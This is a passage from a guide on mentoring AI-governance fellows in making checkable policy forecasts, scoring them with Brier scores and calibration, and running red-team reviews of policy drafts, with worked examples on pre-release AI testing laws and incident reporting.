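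| By 30 June 2027, the government publishes the voluntary framework | 15% | Weaker, because secrecy was one reason for a law |
| By 30 June 2027, a congressional committee approves a bill requiring testing before release | 55% | The same |
| By 31 December 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta confirms releasing its most capable model without first offering the government access | 10% | Stronger |
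| By 31 December 2029, Congress passes the law | 30% | The same |
| If the law passes, the agency publishes its criteria within a year | 55% | Stronger |
| If the law passes, the agency reports within two years that every covered model got the full 30 days of testing | 60% | Stronger |
| If the law passes, the agency reports within two years that its testers found a serious flaw that the developer fixed before release | 45% | Stronger |
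| If the law passes, a court or inspector general finds within two years that officials used the access to extract concessions unrelated to security | 15% | Weaker |
| Between 2030 and 2032, the government attributes an attack costing at least $1 billion to someone's use of an American frontier model | 24% if the law passes, 18% if it does not | Hard to say |

Three of the claims would weaken the case for the law if they came true. Writers can easily leave such claims out, because once they have settled on a recommendation they tend to think of predictions that would support it. The mentee expects one of the three, the claim about auditors, to come true. If it does, it should weaken the case only slightly, because hiring an auditor is a small step compared with handing over an unreleased model.

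Two claims leave the advice where it was, because they test only the mentee's understanding of Congress.

The mentee's numbers are based partly on two official AI deadlines from 2026. The June order required agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, by 2 July, and the White House launched it in mid-July. The framework was due on 1 August, and the administration reportedly finished it early that month. Both deadlines slipped by days or weeks, so the mentee allows the companies an extra month to hire auditors. Two deadlines are weak evidence for 70%, and they applied to agencies, not companies.

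The claim about refusing access has a different weakness. If no company refuses, the mentee may conclude that the voluntary system works, but the Center for American Progress would reply that companies are afraid to refuse. No company would refuse in either case, so checking the claim can't show which explanation is right. A claim about whether companies keep giving access after a change of president might be a better test, but it would take years to check.

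The mentee would know whether three of the ten claims were right by the middle of 2027, and a fourth by the end of that year. Only the claim about auditors would be settled during a fellowship running from January to April.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

In the last row of the table, the mentee recommends the law but gives a higher probability of a major attack if it passes (24%) than if it doesn't (18%). Both numbers can be right even if the law makes attacks less likely.

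A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some other event takes place. The trap is that whatever causes the law to pass may also affect the risk of an attack. AsiaOne quotes a policy analyst, Ed Mills, who thinks that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the President's opposition. A crisis would also be a sign that models are dangerous and that attackers know how to use them. The mentee's figures come from these assumptions:

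| Before 2030 | Probability | Law passes | Major attack with the law | Major attack without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious AI incident | 20% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| No serious incident | 80% | 20% | 10% | 15% |

In both rows, the law reduces the chance of an attack. Out of 100 possible futures in these proportions, 20 have an incident and 80 do not. The law passes in 14 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, or 30 in all. Attacks follow in 40% of the 14 and 10% of the 16, which is 7.2 futures out of 30, or 24%. The law does not pass in the other 70 futures, six of which have an incident. Attacks follow in 50% of those six and 15% of the other 64, which is 12.6 futures out of 70, or 18%.

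Nearly half of the futures with the law had an incident, compared with about one in twelve of those without it, so the mentee has to hold the mix of futures fixed to find the law's effect. There would be 16 attacks if the law passed in all 100 futures and 22 if it passed in none. The law therefore cuts the risk by six percentage points, although simply comparing the two conditional forecasts would make it appear to raise the risk by six.

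Economists and epidemiologists call this problem confounding. The mentee can reduce it by making separate forecasts for futures with and without a serious incident, as in the table. This accounts for only one shared cause, and there may be others, such as a Congress that passes the law and also funds better cyber defence. The causal estimate ("the law would cut the risk by about six points") is therefore worth writing on a separate line, with its reasons and a note that no event will show whether it was right.

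The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among the organisation's main work, with policies for reducing nuclear risk as the example. The institute puts such long-term problems to panels of experts and skilled forecasters. The same problem arises with these forecasts, because a frightening crisis could both lead governments to sign an arms agreement and make war more likely. Even excellent answers to a conditional question can therefore give readers the wrong idea of what a policy does.

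### When the condition never happens

If Congress does not pass the law by the end of 2029, the four claims that begin "If the law passes" become void, and the mentee should leave them out of any score rather than mark them right or wrong. The mentee estimates a 70% chance of this, and may therefore learn very little from a record made up mostly of such claims.

Claims that become void when their condition isn't met also let writers be careless. Someone who writes "if Congress bans all frontier training, China will follow within a year: 90%" will almost certainly never be proved wrong, because Congress is so unlikely to pass such a ban. A reader who sees such a number should ask how likely the condition is.

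Writing the forecast as a pair helps because one of the two can always be checked. For the claim about a major attack, the mentee gives one probability with the law and another without it. The outcome shows how well the mentee predicts attacks under the conditions that occurred, but gives no direct evidence about the other forecast.

The condition needs rules as precise as those for the outcome. Congress might pass a law that gives the government access for ten days, or only to models with advanced cyber capabilities. If the mentee decides only afterwards whether such a law counts, they will be tempted to count it when the results are good. In this record, the simplest rule is to count any binding duty on private developers to give the government access before public release, however long the access lasts.

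### Early signs in long disputes

When people disagree about an event so distant that they won't learn the outcome while it is still useful, they can look for a near-term indicator, meaning an event whose outcome will be clear soon and should shift their views on the distant question. Adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on questions or tests that both sides accept as fair, suits this search well. The Forecasting Research Institute applies this method to debates about the future of AI.

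Suppose a mentee thinks there is a 60% chance that voluntary access will have broken down by 2035, while the mentor thinks the chance is 20%. They consider whether a leading company will refuse access by the end of 2027. Each estimates how likely a refusal is, and how likely a breakdown by 2035 would be with and without one.

| | Chance of a refusal by 2028 | Breakdown by 2035 if one happens | Breakdown by 2035 if none happens |
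|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | 25% | 84% | 52% |
| Mentor | 10% | 56% | 16% |

These answers are consistent with the original figures, since 0.25 × 84% + 0.75 × 52% gives the mentee's 60%, and the same calculation with the mentor's answers gives 20%. The two start 40 points apart. A refusal would reduce the gap to 28 points. No refusal, the more likely result, would reduce it to 36, leaving nine-tenths of the disagreement.

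That is little to learn from a year's wait, but knowing it in advance lets them try other indicators and keep the one they expect to change their views most. If none of the indicators would change either person's view much, their disagreement probably comes from general beliefs about companies and governments, and they would do better to argue about those directly.

### What checkable claims leave out

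The most serious objection to this method is that it rewards people for writing about whatever is easy to check. Casper and colleagues make a related argument about regulation, that a policy process which demands strong evidence before acting will neglect harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure. For instance, researchers can easily spot a language model's openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler biases in its associations persist. A mentee who wants a good record has a similar incentive to favour questions that are easy to check. It is much easier to predict whether six companies will hire auditors than whether government testers would recognise a dangerous model.

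When disasters are rare, a clean record may be weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this success led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Suppose the mentee thinks that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year without the law and a 1% chance with it. Halving the risk would be a great achievement, but it would only raise the chance of three years without a catastrophe from 94% to 97%, so three such years would barely help the mentee judge whether the law had reduced the risk.

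The objection is a good reason not to judge a recommendation by its checkable parts alone, but a weaker reason to leave them out, because omitting the claim about auditors would not make the claim about catastrophe easier to assess. The mentee can put the important claims first, including those that no source will settle, and let a mentor judge the arguments for them. The checkable claims then test some of the underlying assumptions. For example, if testers report no serious flaws in three years, the idea that access prevents disasters looks weaker, although the models may simply have been safe.

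A mentee can also recommend policies that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks. They also warn that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have used calls for more evidence to delay action. The annual report in the mentee's proposal is based on the same reasoning. Without it, three of the ten claims would have a much poorer source or no obvious source at all.

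Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that vetting models before release would give the White House enormous leverage over AI companies, which it could use to restrict speech. Part of this warning is a prediction, which the claim about officials extracting concessions would test. But two people could agree that vetting carries a 15% chance of proven abuse and cuts the risk of a major attack by six points, and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. The Swift Centre's two predictions describe what would happen, but they don't address which future is better.

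The mentee should therefore write the value judgement on its own line, without a probability: "I would accept this risk of abuse for this reduction in attacks." Nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong in 2032, but a mentor can test it now by asking whether the mentee would accept the same trade under a president they distrusted.

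## Practising forecasts and scoring them

By the middle of 2027, the mentee who wrote ten claims about pre-release access will have answers to three, too few to reveal much about the mentee's judgement. A mentee can get answers faster by also forecasting dozens of questions, chosen partly because they resolve soon, and scoring the results. The scores can show whether events the mentee calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and whether the mentee can tell bills that will pass from bills that won't.

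### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual measure in 1950. For yes-or-no questions the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of questions, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The table shows scores for five forecasts with invented outcomes.

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
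| A committee votes on an AI testing bill by March | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A company misses its deadline for hiring an auditor | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| An agency publishes a draft rule by April | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| A state passes a law on AI incidents | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| A court blocks a chip export rule | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.94, so the Brier score is 0.94 ÷ 5, or about 0.19. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The mentee did slightly better than that, and one confident miss accounts for two-thirds of the total.

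Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including "no". On a yes-or-no question the two gaps are equal, so each score is exactly twice as large and the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses the longer scale. On that scale, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not, compared with 0.01 and 0.81 on the shorter one. Readers need to know which scale a source uses, because a score of 0.30 is worse than answering 50% every time on the shorter scale and much better on the longer one.

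Squaring the gap means that mentees get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a mentee rightly believes that an event is 70% likely. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 90% to look decisive worsens it to 0.25, and saying 100% worsens it to 0.30.

Forecasters can also change their forecasts while a question is open. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that ran four years of forecasting experiments, scored each forecast daily until the forecaster changed it, then averaged the daily scores. If a question stays open for 30 days and the event happens, a mentee who says 40% for the first 20 days and 90% for the last ten scores 0.24. Switching to 90% after ten days instead improves the score to 0.13.

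Scores also depend heavily on how hard the questions are. A mentee who picks questions with obvious answers will score close to zero without any skill. Two people's scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions or if someone adjusts for difficulty. The project adjusted by comparing each forecaster's score on each question with the average score on that question.

### Calibration and telling events apart

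A good Brier score takes two different abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. The other ability, which forecasters call resolution or discrimination, is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. ("Discrimination" is clearer here, since a question's resolution is also the moment it gets its answer.)

Imagine that three fellows forecast the same 100 bills, of which 30 pass. Mei knows only that about 30% of such bills pass, so she says 30% every time. Tom and Ruth both notice that 40 of the bills have a powerful sponsor. Twenty-four of those 40 pass, but only six of the other 60 do.

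| Fellow | Forecast for the 40 bills | Forecast for the 60 bills | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Tom | 60% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Ruth | 90% | 10% | 0.19 |

Mei is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are no help to anyone deciding which bill to work on. Ruth separates the bills as well as Tom does, and her only fault is overconfidence. The score splits neatly into these parts:

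Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + unavoidable uncertainty

The unavoidable uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, for everyone. Discrimination lowers Tom's and Ruth's scores by 0.06 each, and Ruth's calibration error raises hers by 0.036.

The two faults need different remedies. Ruth could correct her overconfidence within a day by saying 60% whenever she feels 90% sure, but Mei has to learn about Congress to improve her forecasts.

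Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because in a small group the share of events that happen can differ widely from the forecast probability by chance. If a perfectly calibrated mentee makes ten independent forecasts of 80%, there is about a 97% chance that six to ten of the events will happen. A mentee who sees only six happen doesn't yet have a good reason to become more cautious.

### A practice routine

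The following routine would fit into a twelve-week fellowship.

1. Choose 20 to 30 questions that resolve before the programme ends, spread over different topics. Public platforms such as Metaculus have many with rules already written. RAND runs one too, the RAND Forecasting Initiative.
2. Forecast alone. Start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, then adjust for what is unusual about this case. Save the number and two lines of reasons.
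3. Compare the number with those of other fellows, and with a public forecast if there is one.
4. Update, at least once a week for questions in the news, and keep the old numbers.
5. Score each question when it resolves, and group the forecasts into bands such as 60–80% to check calibration.
6. Discuss the reasons. A mentor with an hour a week can't go through 30 questions, so it makes sense to pick two or three on which the fellows disagree most, including some that are still open.

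The order of the second and third steps matters because a mentee who sees the group's number first may adopt it. The mentee's score would probably improve, but it would be a poor measure of their own judgement.

In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, volunteers reported spending about four hours a week on forecasting and writing down their reasons. A fellow who did the same for twelve weeks would spend 48 hours, more than a full working week, so a shorter list of questions may be wiser. The evidence for the individual steps comes mostly from forecasting tournaments on world politics, not from AI governance trainees.

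### What training, practice and teams added

IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, held four annual forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project won. Each year its volunteers chose questions from a list of 100 to 150 that intelligence agencies considered important, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

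The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or no training. The training took at most an hour and covered base rates, updating on new evidence, averaging independent estimates, the difference between calibration and discrimination, and common biases. In the first year, the project also tested "scenario training", which taught people to question assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. In later years, it added some political science to the training.

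| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is a modest gain for very little effort. The comparison included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, which could distort it if training affected who kept going. This probably doesn't explain the result, since Mellers and colleagues analysed nearly 1,600 first-year forecasters and also found that training helped.

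It is less clear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Those who ticked comparison classes, meaning base rates from similar past cases, were more accurate. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, these forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best principle. The political science principles were not associated with better forecasts. Forecasters chose what to tick, so the difference may only show that careful forecasters preferred base rates. Still, a mentee's first hour of training seems better spent on base rates than on theories of international relations.

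Forecasters returning from an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, although they had seen their scores on dozens of resolved questions. This fits the laboratory evidence that people learn slowly from outcomes. Forecasters who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in most years, which the project's researchers interpreted as a benefit of focused practice. However, frequent updaters also use fresher news, and they chose how often to update, so the link doesn't show that practice improved their judgement.

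Working in a team made a bigger difference than training. In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts made at different stages of the same questions, scored on the 0-to-2 scale.

| First-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
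|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Teams without training had a small lead in the first week but a large one by the last, after members had time to share articles and argue. Members who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate. Seeing other people's forecasts without their reasons helped much less, which supports the sixth step of the routine. The teams were also taught to criticise each other constructively, so fellows who only share a chat channel may gain less.

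The project then put the best 2% of first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into five teams of 12. Their score in the last week of a question was 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams that year. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average, as it would have if they had just been lucky. AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. Some people are therefore reliably better than others at forecasting, and more practice may not close the gap for a mentee whose score is mediocre after one season.

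### How forecasts about AI have turned out

The Good Judgment Project's questions were about politics and economics. When forecasting AI, skilled people have often made the same mistake as each other.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, adds that the superforecasters underestimated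 AI progress the most. Language models beat expectations on three tests, including one of competition mathematics.

A later group of forecasters did better. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
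|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

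The median forecasts were close on most of the tests but not on AI's effects in the world. Revenue was nearly double what the forecasters expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. They also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised its ratings for cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and the median forecasters had put the probabilities at 60%, 30% and 65%. Epoch AI calls two of these forecasts correct, but the Brier score for all three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

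In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, checks his own forecasts along with other people's. He had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026. Todd traces his errors to two habits. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as tiny, when on the relevant scale it was as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

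Some AI forecasts have been too fast, so a mentee would not improve every forecast by making it faster. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. Todd thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may also have been too high. He was right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

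Far fewer policy forecasts have been scored. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Its breakdown by topic covers the 59 predictions made up to 2024. With partial hits again counted as half, predictions about policy scored 67%, research 63% and geopolitics 38%.

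The report concludes that it is better at predicting technology and its builders than governments and dealmakers. Six policy predictions and four geopolitical ones are too few to support much of a comparison. Together, those ten score 55%, and changing one verdict would move that by up to ten points. The report's writers also grade their own predictions, and they attach no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. A mentee who wants to know how predictable AI policy is will learn more from keeping separate scores for policy and capability questions than from this record.

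In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The prediction should still be scored as a miss. A mentor discussing it could credit the writers with seeing where the conflict was heading, and ask why they expected it so soon.

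Even scoring a forecast can be difficult when its wording is loose. A forecaster writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave AI a 20% chance of writing a paper in 2026 that "could get published" in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, AI had solved more than a dozen open problems, but readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough for a journal. The forecaster concluded that the prediction had come true in spirit, but a Brier score can only be calculated from a definite outcome.

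### Why twenty questions may count as three

A mentee who expects AI progress to slow down may make low forecasts for mathematics, hacking, software and revenue. If progress then speeds up, the mentee will see four errors that all come from one mistaken assumption.

The usual formula for this problem takes n questions and the average correlation r between the errors on any two of them:

Effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

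A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. Twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.3 are worth 20 ÷ 6.7, or about three, independent questions. Two hundred questions of the same kind would still be worth only 3.3, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real figure for AI questions is unknown. Choosing varied questions helps a lot if it reduces the correlation. Suppose the mentee picks four questions on each of five topics, such as AI tests, committee votes, court cases, company promises and chip exports. If the correlation is 0.3 within each topic and zero between topics, the 20 questions give about as much information as 10.5 independent ones.

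Correlation between questions also makes it risky to rank fellows after one season. The most optimistic fellow may win on every capability question because AI advanced quickly that year, and might have lost on all of them in a slower year. By asking for reasons, a mentor can find out whether the winner noticed something specific, such as a change in how companies train models, or would have given high numbers in any year.

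### Scoring questions that resolve too late

Many important questions in AI governance won't resolve for decades, and counterfactual ones never will. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters. The organiser divides skilled people into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Whoever comes closest wins, so the organiser can score the forecasts without knowing the true answer.

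The method relies on forecasters expecting the other group to search seriously for the truth, because then the best way to predict that group's answer is to do the same. But lazy answers can also match. If everyone answers zero to a question about deaths in future pandemics, nobody gains by doing research. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy outcome disappears if the prize is large enough, all participants expect careful research to lead to the same answer, and everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard. They also suggest keeping the groups anonymous to each other, so that friends can't coordinate.

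Their first study tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy (ordinary scoring), another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third for prizes awarded at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the random prizes. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes that people considered possible.

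The second study used questions without answers. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. They had to assume that each policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed, which avoids the problem with conditional forecasts. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Both teams ranked masks combined with a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective option. Together, the forecasters expected it to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

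The teams could agree with each other and still be wrong. Their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and about 379,000 died. The teams had no contact with each other, but they could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and so make the same error. Later studies supported some of their rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters ranked first among single policies, was weaker.

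Shared error is a particular danger in forecasting AI. Suppose that in 2022 a fellow gave a 60% chance to a rapid advance and a panel of superforecasters gave 20%. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised the fellow (0.6 − 0.2)², or 0.16, for disagreeing with a panel that turned out to be wrong. The fellow would also have had an incentive to report 20% next time. Even in the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

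Fellows can reduce this problem by writing down two numbers, their own belief and their prediction of the other group's median. Only the prediction affects the reciprocal score. A large gap between the two numbers means the fellow thinks the others are missing something, which is a good subject for the next meeting.

### From next month's vote to the next decade

The questions in Mellers and colleagues' study stayed open for an average of 102 days. According to AI Impacts, Philip Tetlock, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders, found that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. But in his earlier research on political experts, Tetlock wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

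Slow-moving subjects may be an exception. Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Subject knowledge can therefore remain useful for decades in some fields, though it is hard to know in advance which. Nuclear programmes take years to build and leave visible traces. Some parts of AI governance, such as the construction of chip factories, may resemble them, but the abilities of AI models have changed far too quickly for the comparison to hold.

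The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a different test of transfer. Its superforecasters had proven records, but on questions that took roughly three years to resolve, they were no more accurate overall than the specialists, and they were less accurate on AI progress. Both groups beat the public, so general forecasting skill was valuable, but it did not make up for whatever the superforecasters misunderstood about AI.

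The step from forecasting to policy advice is larger still. A recommendation depends on what a policy would cause, and the Good Judgment Project measured only how well people predicted events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. That result is a warning for human forecasters too, although people may not fail in the same way. A good Brier score on short-term questions is some evidence that a mentee weighs news sensibly and admits uncertainty. It should raise a mentor's trust in the mentee's one-year forecasts more than in their ten-year forecasts, and give only slight support to their policy advice.

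### AI forecasters as a benchmark

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

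Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, so they lacked the advantage of working in teams. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

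Metaculus avoids the problem by running live contests between its professional forecasters and AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, though humans still took the top four individual places. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

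Unlike earlier learners, mentees can get a good AI forecast within minutes. It is a rough substitute for the correct probabilities that helped the medical students in the laboratory. A mentee could write down 30% for a committee vote, see that an AI forecaster's estimate is 65%, and that same day look for the reason they differ. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI governance trainees learn faster this way, but it is easy to try, as long as the mentee commits to a number before seeing the AI's.

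A large gap between the mentee's forecast and the AI's doesn't prove the mentee wrong, so both should be recorded and scored later. It also helps to know where the AI got its number. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the price they saw. A mentee who copies a market or an AI will therefore score well without learning anything. If the AI's only explanation is that the market price is 65%, the mentee still has to find out why.

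AI forecasters are least useful as a benchmark for questions about AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. On such questions, a mentee who agrees with the human and AI forecasters may just be making the same mistake. If a mentee disagrees for a specific reason, such as a recent jump in scores on related tests, a mentor should be slow to talk them out of it.

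## Red-team review of drafts

A policy draft can get useful criticism within a week, long before anyone could know whether the policy works. In a red-team review, people assigned to find where a draft fails read it and write objections. The Swift Centre's judges graded finished entries, whereas red-team reviewers work while the author can still change the text. (At AI companies, "red-teaming" usually means attacking an AI system to provoke dangerous behaviour, which is a different activity.)

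A review can expose a plain error, such as a wrong account of an agency's powers. It can also expose an assumption the author hasn't noticed, opponents the draft ignores, or a step that nobody could carry out. The author can usually check these within days.

Reviewers can't establish whether the policy a draft proposes would work. A reviewer who says a law will fail is making a forecast as untested as the author's. If a draft survives review, the author learns only that these reviewers did not find a fatal flaw in the time they had.

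### The procedure

1. The author states the main claim in one sentence and lists the assumptions it depends on. In a paper on AI policy, the policy institute Chatham House recommends flagging assumptions as assumptions, asking whose interests they serve, and considering what follows if they are false. For example, if a policy depends on AI performance continuing to grow steadily, its author should work out what harm the policy would do if performance levelled off.
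2. The mentor chooses two to four reviewers with different knowledge and politics, including at least one who is likely to oppose the recommendation.
3. Each reviewer writes objections alone, before any meeting, for the same reason that fellows forecast alone before comparing numbers. An objection should quote the sentence at issue, explain what is wrong with it, and say whether the problem is fatal or minor.
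4. The author answers every objection in writing, by changing the draft, rejecting the objection with a reason, or marking the point as unsettled. The group then meets to discuss the answers that a reviewer disputes.
5. The mentor records which objections changed the draft, and how.

The author must be free to reject objections, because some are wrong. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. About 8% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer were wrong or unclear, compared with about 21% from the worst. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its level of significance only 60% of the time.

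Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on AI governance trainees. The evidence for its parts comes from psychology experiments, intelligence analysis and scientific peer review.

### One recommendation and four objections

Suppose a mentee drafts this recommendation: "Congress should require AI developers to report every serious incident to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) within 72 hours, and NIST should publish the reports." Four invented reviewers object to it.

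| Reviewer | Objection | Author's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Former regulator | NIST develops standards and does not police companies, so nobody would enforce the duty | Accepted. The Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, will receive the reports and have the power to issue fines |
| Engineer at a hospital that runs its own copy of a model | Developers may never hear what happens on a customer's servers | Accepted. The duty will also cover organisations that run the models |
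| Lawyer for an AI company | Published reports will become evidence in lawsuits, so companies will fight the bill and, if it passes, look less hard for incidents | Partly accepted. Reports will be confidential, but outsiders need a public summary to learn from |
| Emergency planner | "Serious" is undefined, and nobody will know the cause after 72 hours | Accepted. A short notice will come first and the causes later |

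The revised version reads: "Congress should require organisations that develop or run frontier AI models to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning that a model may have contributed to a death or to damage above $10 million, and to report the causes within 60 days. The department should keep the reports confidential, publish a yearly summary, and fine organisations that fail to report."

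This is clumsier than the original, but an official could start to carry it out. It also has a new weak point, the $10 million figure, which the author has no basis for yet and should add to the list of assumptions. The review brought the lawyer's prediction that companies will look less hard for incidents to the author's attention, but only experience with such a law could show whether it is right.

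### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

An author lists assumptions alone, so the list can include only those the author notices. The other common methods bring in a different point of view. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the draft, whatever they privately think, while a sincere dissenter argues against it because they believe it is wrong. In a premortem, everyone imagines that the policy has already failed and explains why.

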